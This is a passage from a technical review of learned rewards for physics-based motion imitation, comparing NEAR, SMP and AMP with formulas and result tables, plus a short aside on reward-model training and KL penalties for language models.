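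Reward models for language models raise the same issues. The reward model usually stays fixed while the language model learns from it. A common loss for training the reward model is $-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for two responses and people preferred A to B. This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so it does not set their overall level. Text is discrete, so a gradient penalty would have to act on the vectors that represent the words, and a point halfway between two responses usually corresponds to no text.

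A common safeguard instead subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give to the response. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that is a million times more likely under the trained model than under the reference model loses about 1.4 points. This limits how far the policy can move from the reference model and still increase its total reward, whatever the slope of the reward model. None of the imitation experiments above tests a gradient penalty in this setting.

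### Learning a slope from noisy expert data

NEAR and SMP train a reward on noisy copies of expert motion, so the network learns what to do at a distance from the data before the policy starts training. In NEAR, Diwan and colleagues take an expert transition $x$, add Gaussian noise to get $x'=x+\sigma n$, and train a network $e$ whose output should be higher for more expert-like motion. With that sign, the target for its gradient is

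$$\nabla e(x',\sigma)=\frac{x-x'}{\sigma^2}=-\frac{n}{\sigma}$$

A gradient penalty acts on the same kind of quantity, but here the target is a vector instead of a norm, so it specifies which way the reward should rise as well as how steeply. DRAGAN also samples noisy copies of real data, but it specifies only the size of the gradient at those points.

NEAR uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01, each about 14% smaller than the last. All of them share one network, with $e(x,\sigma)=e(x)/\sigma$. Substituting this into the formula above gives a target of $-n$ for the gradient of $e(x)$, and the length of $n$ is about $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. If the input joins two of NEAR's 105-number states, the target slope is about 14.5 at every noise level. The noisy samples typically lie between 0.15 and 290 units from the original, so the network learns a fairly constant slope towards the expert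 across that range. Far from the data, many expert samples could have produced the same noisy point, so the gradient points towards an average of them, not necessarily the nearest one.

During policy training, NEAR moves from high noise to low noise as the policy improves, and moves back if the policy gets worse. But since the noise levels share one network, they all rank motions in the same order, and moving to the next level only multiplies the learned reward by about 1.17.

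This fits the results for walking and running, where switching noise levels made little difference compared with a fixed level of about 9.2. For the crane pose, the average pose error was 0.94 with switching and 1.38 without it, though the runs without it varied widely.

Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with penalised AMP, running each method five times on each task without a task reward.

| Motion | Number of clips | NEAR pose error | AMP pose error |
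|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR's motions were closer to the expert's in smoothness than AMP's on four of the six tasks. The evaluation used only the 20 highest-rewarded trajectories from thousands of starting poses, so it may have missed many failures. No experiment ran AMP without its gradient penalty or with the penalty applied at other points, so the results compare two complete systems and don't isolate the penalty's effect.

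NEAR did worst with single clips, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating a distribution from so little data. Returns also often dropped after reward switches late in training. Diwan and colleagues suggest that some of the policy's motions suddenly fall outside the region where the new reward is well defined. This is hard to reconcile with the shared network, because a switch only rescales the network's output, which does not change where the reward is well defined. The change in scale could still disrupt the critic.

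### Reusing a diffusion model as a reward

SMP, the method that Mu and colleagues propose as an alternative to a frozen discriminator, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The program adds known noise $\epsilon$ to ten frames of the policy's motion, and the network predicts that noise as $\hat\epsilon$. The basic reward is

$$r=\exp\big(-w\,\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2\big)$$

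The prediction reveals how far the policy is from the data because the network expects the motion underneath the noise to look like the reference clips. Suppose every clip contains the same motion $m$, and the policy produces $\tilde x$. The noisy input is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where a smaller $\bar\alpha$ means more noise. A perfect network subtracts $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,m$ and treats everything left over as noise. Its squared error is then

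$$\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2=\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,\|\tilde x-m\|^2$$

so the reward is a bell-shaped bump around the reference motion, and the noise level sets its width. The table uses $w=1$.

| Distance from the reference | High noise, $\bar\alpha=0.1$ | Medium noise, $\bar\alpha=0.5$ | Low noise, $\bar\alpha=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.368 | 0.0001 |
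| 3 | 0.368 | 0.0001 | About 0 |

High noise gives a useful slope far from the data but is barely sensitive to small errors, while low noise does the opposite. Mu and colleagues therefore take the errors at three of the diffusion model's 50 noise levels, divide each by its running mean so that no level dominates, and average the results. Using only higher noise levels raised the position error on a cartwheel from 0.043 to 0.172 metres. Replacing the three fixed levels with one random level raised the error on a back flip from 0.069 to 0.195 metres. Removing the normalisation tripled the average error on three acrobatic motions. Because the running means change, the reward for the same motion can change too, even though the diffusion model is frozen.

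SMP did much better than the frozen discriminator and roughly matched ordinary AMP. SMP and AMP both averaged a position error of 0.046 metres on the single clips and a style accuracy of 0.962. On a dodgeball task with only running clips as reference data, SMP's return was 0.733 and AMP's was 0.233. A training run took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 with AMP, although SMP's model covered 100 styles and AMP's covered one.

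Generating the starting poses for episodes with the diffusion model may also have helped SMP, because it keeps the policy closer to familiar motion early in training. Some of these poses are physically invalid, for example with one body part passing through another.

SMP's main weakness is that the policy may learn only a few of the available skills, especially with large datasets. A frozen reward does not fall when the policy overuses a skill. If 60% of the reference data are walking and 40% are running, a reward equal to the log-density of these two modes is always higher for walking. An adversarial reward would change once the policy always walked. The discriminator's optimal logit would be $\log(0.6/1)=-0.51$ for walking and much higher for running, which the policy no longer produced.

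A similar problem may explain why NEAR's policies tended to get stuck when a movement and its reverse were equally common in the data. A small back-and-forth motion could then earn a high reward indefinitely.

Mo and colleagues also attached their task adapter to SMP's frozen diffusion model. This improved return and sample efficiency on all five tasks, though the gains in final return were generally smaller than with AMP. The adapter trains on reference clips during policy learning, so the dataset must be kept, which SMP alone avoids. The weight each clip receives depends partly on the policy's own motions, but the adapter's denoising loss does not use those motions as negative examples. If the policy produces an unnatural motion that the diffusion model scores too highly, that loss does not directly lower the motion's reward.
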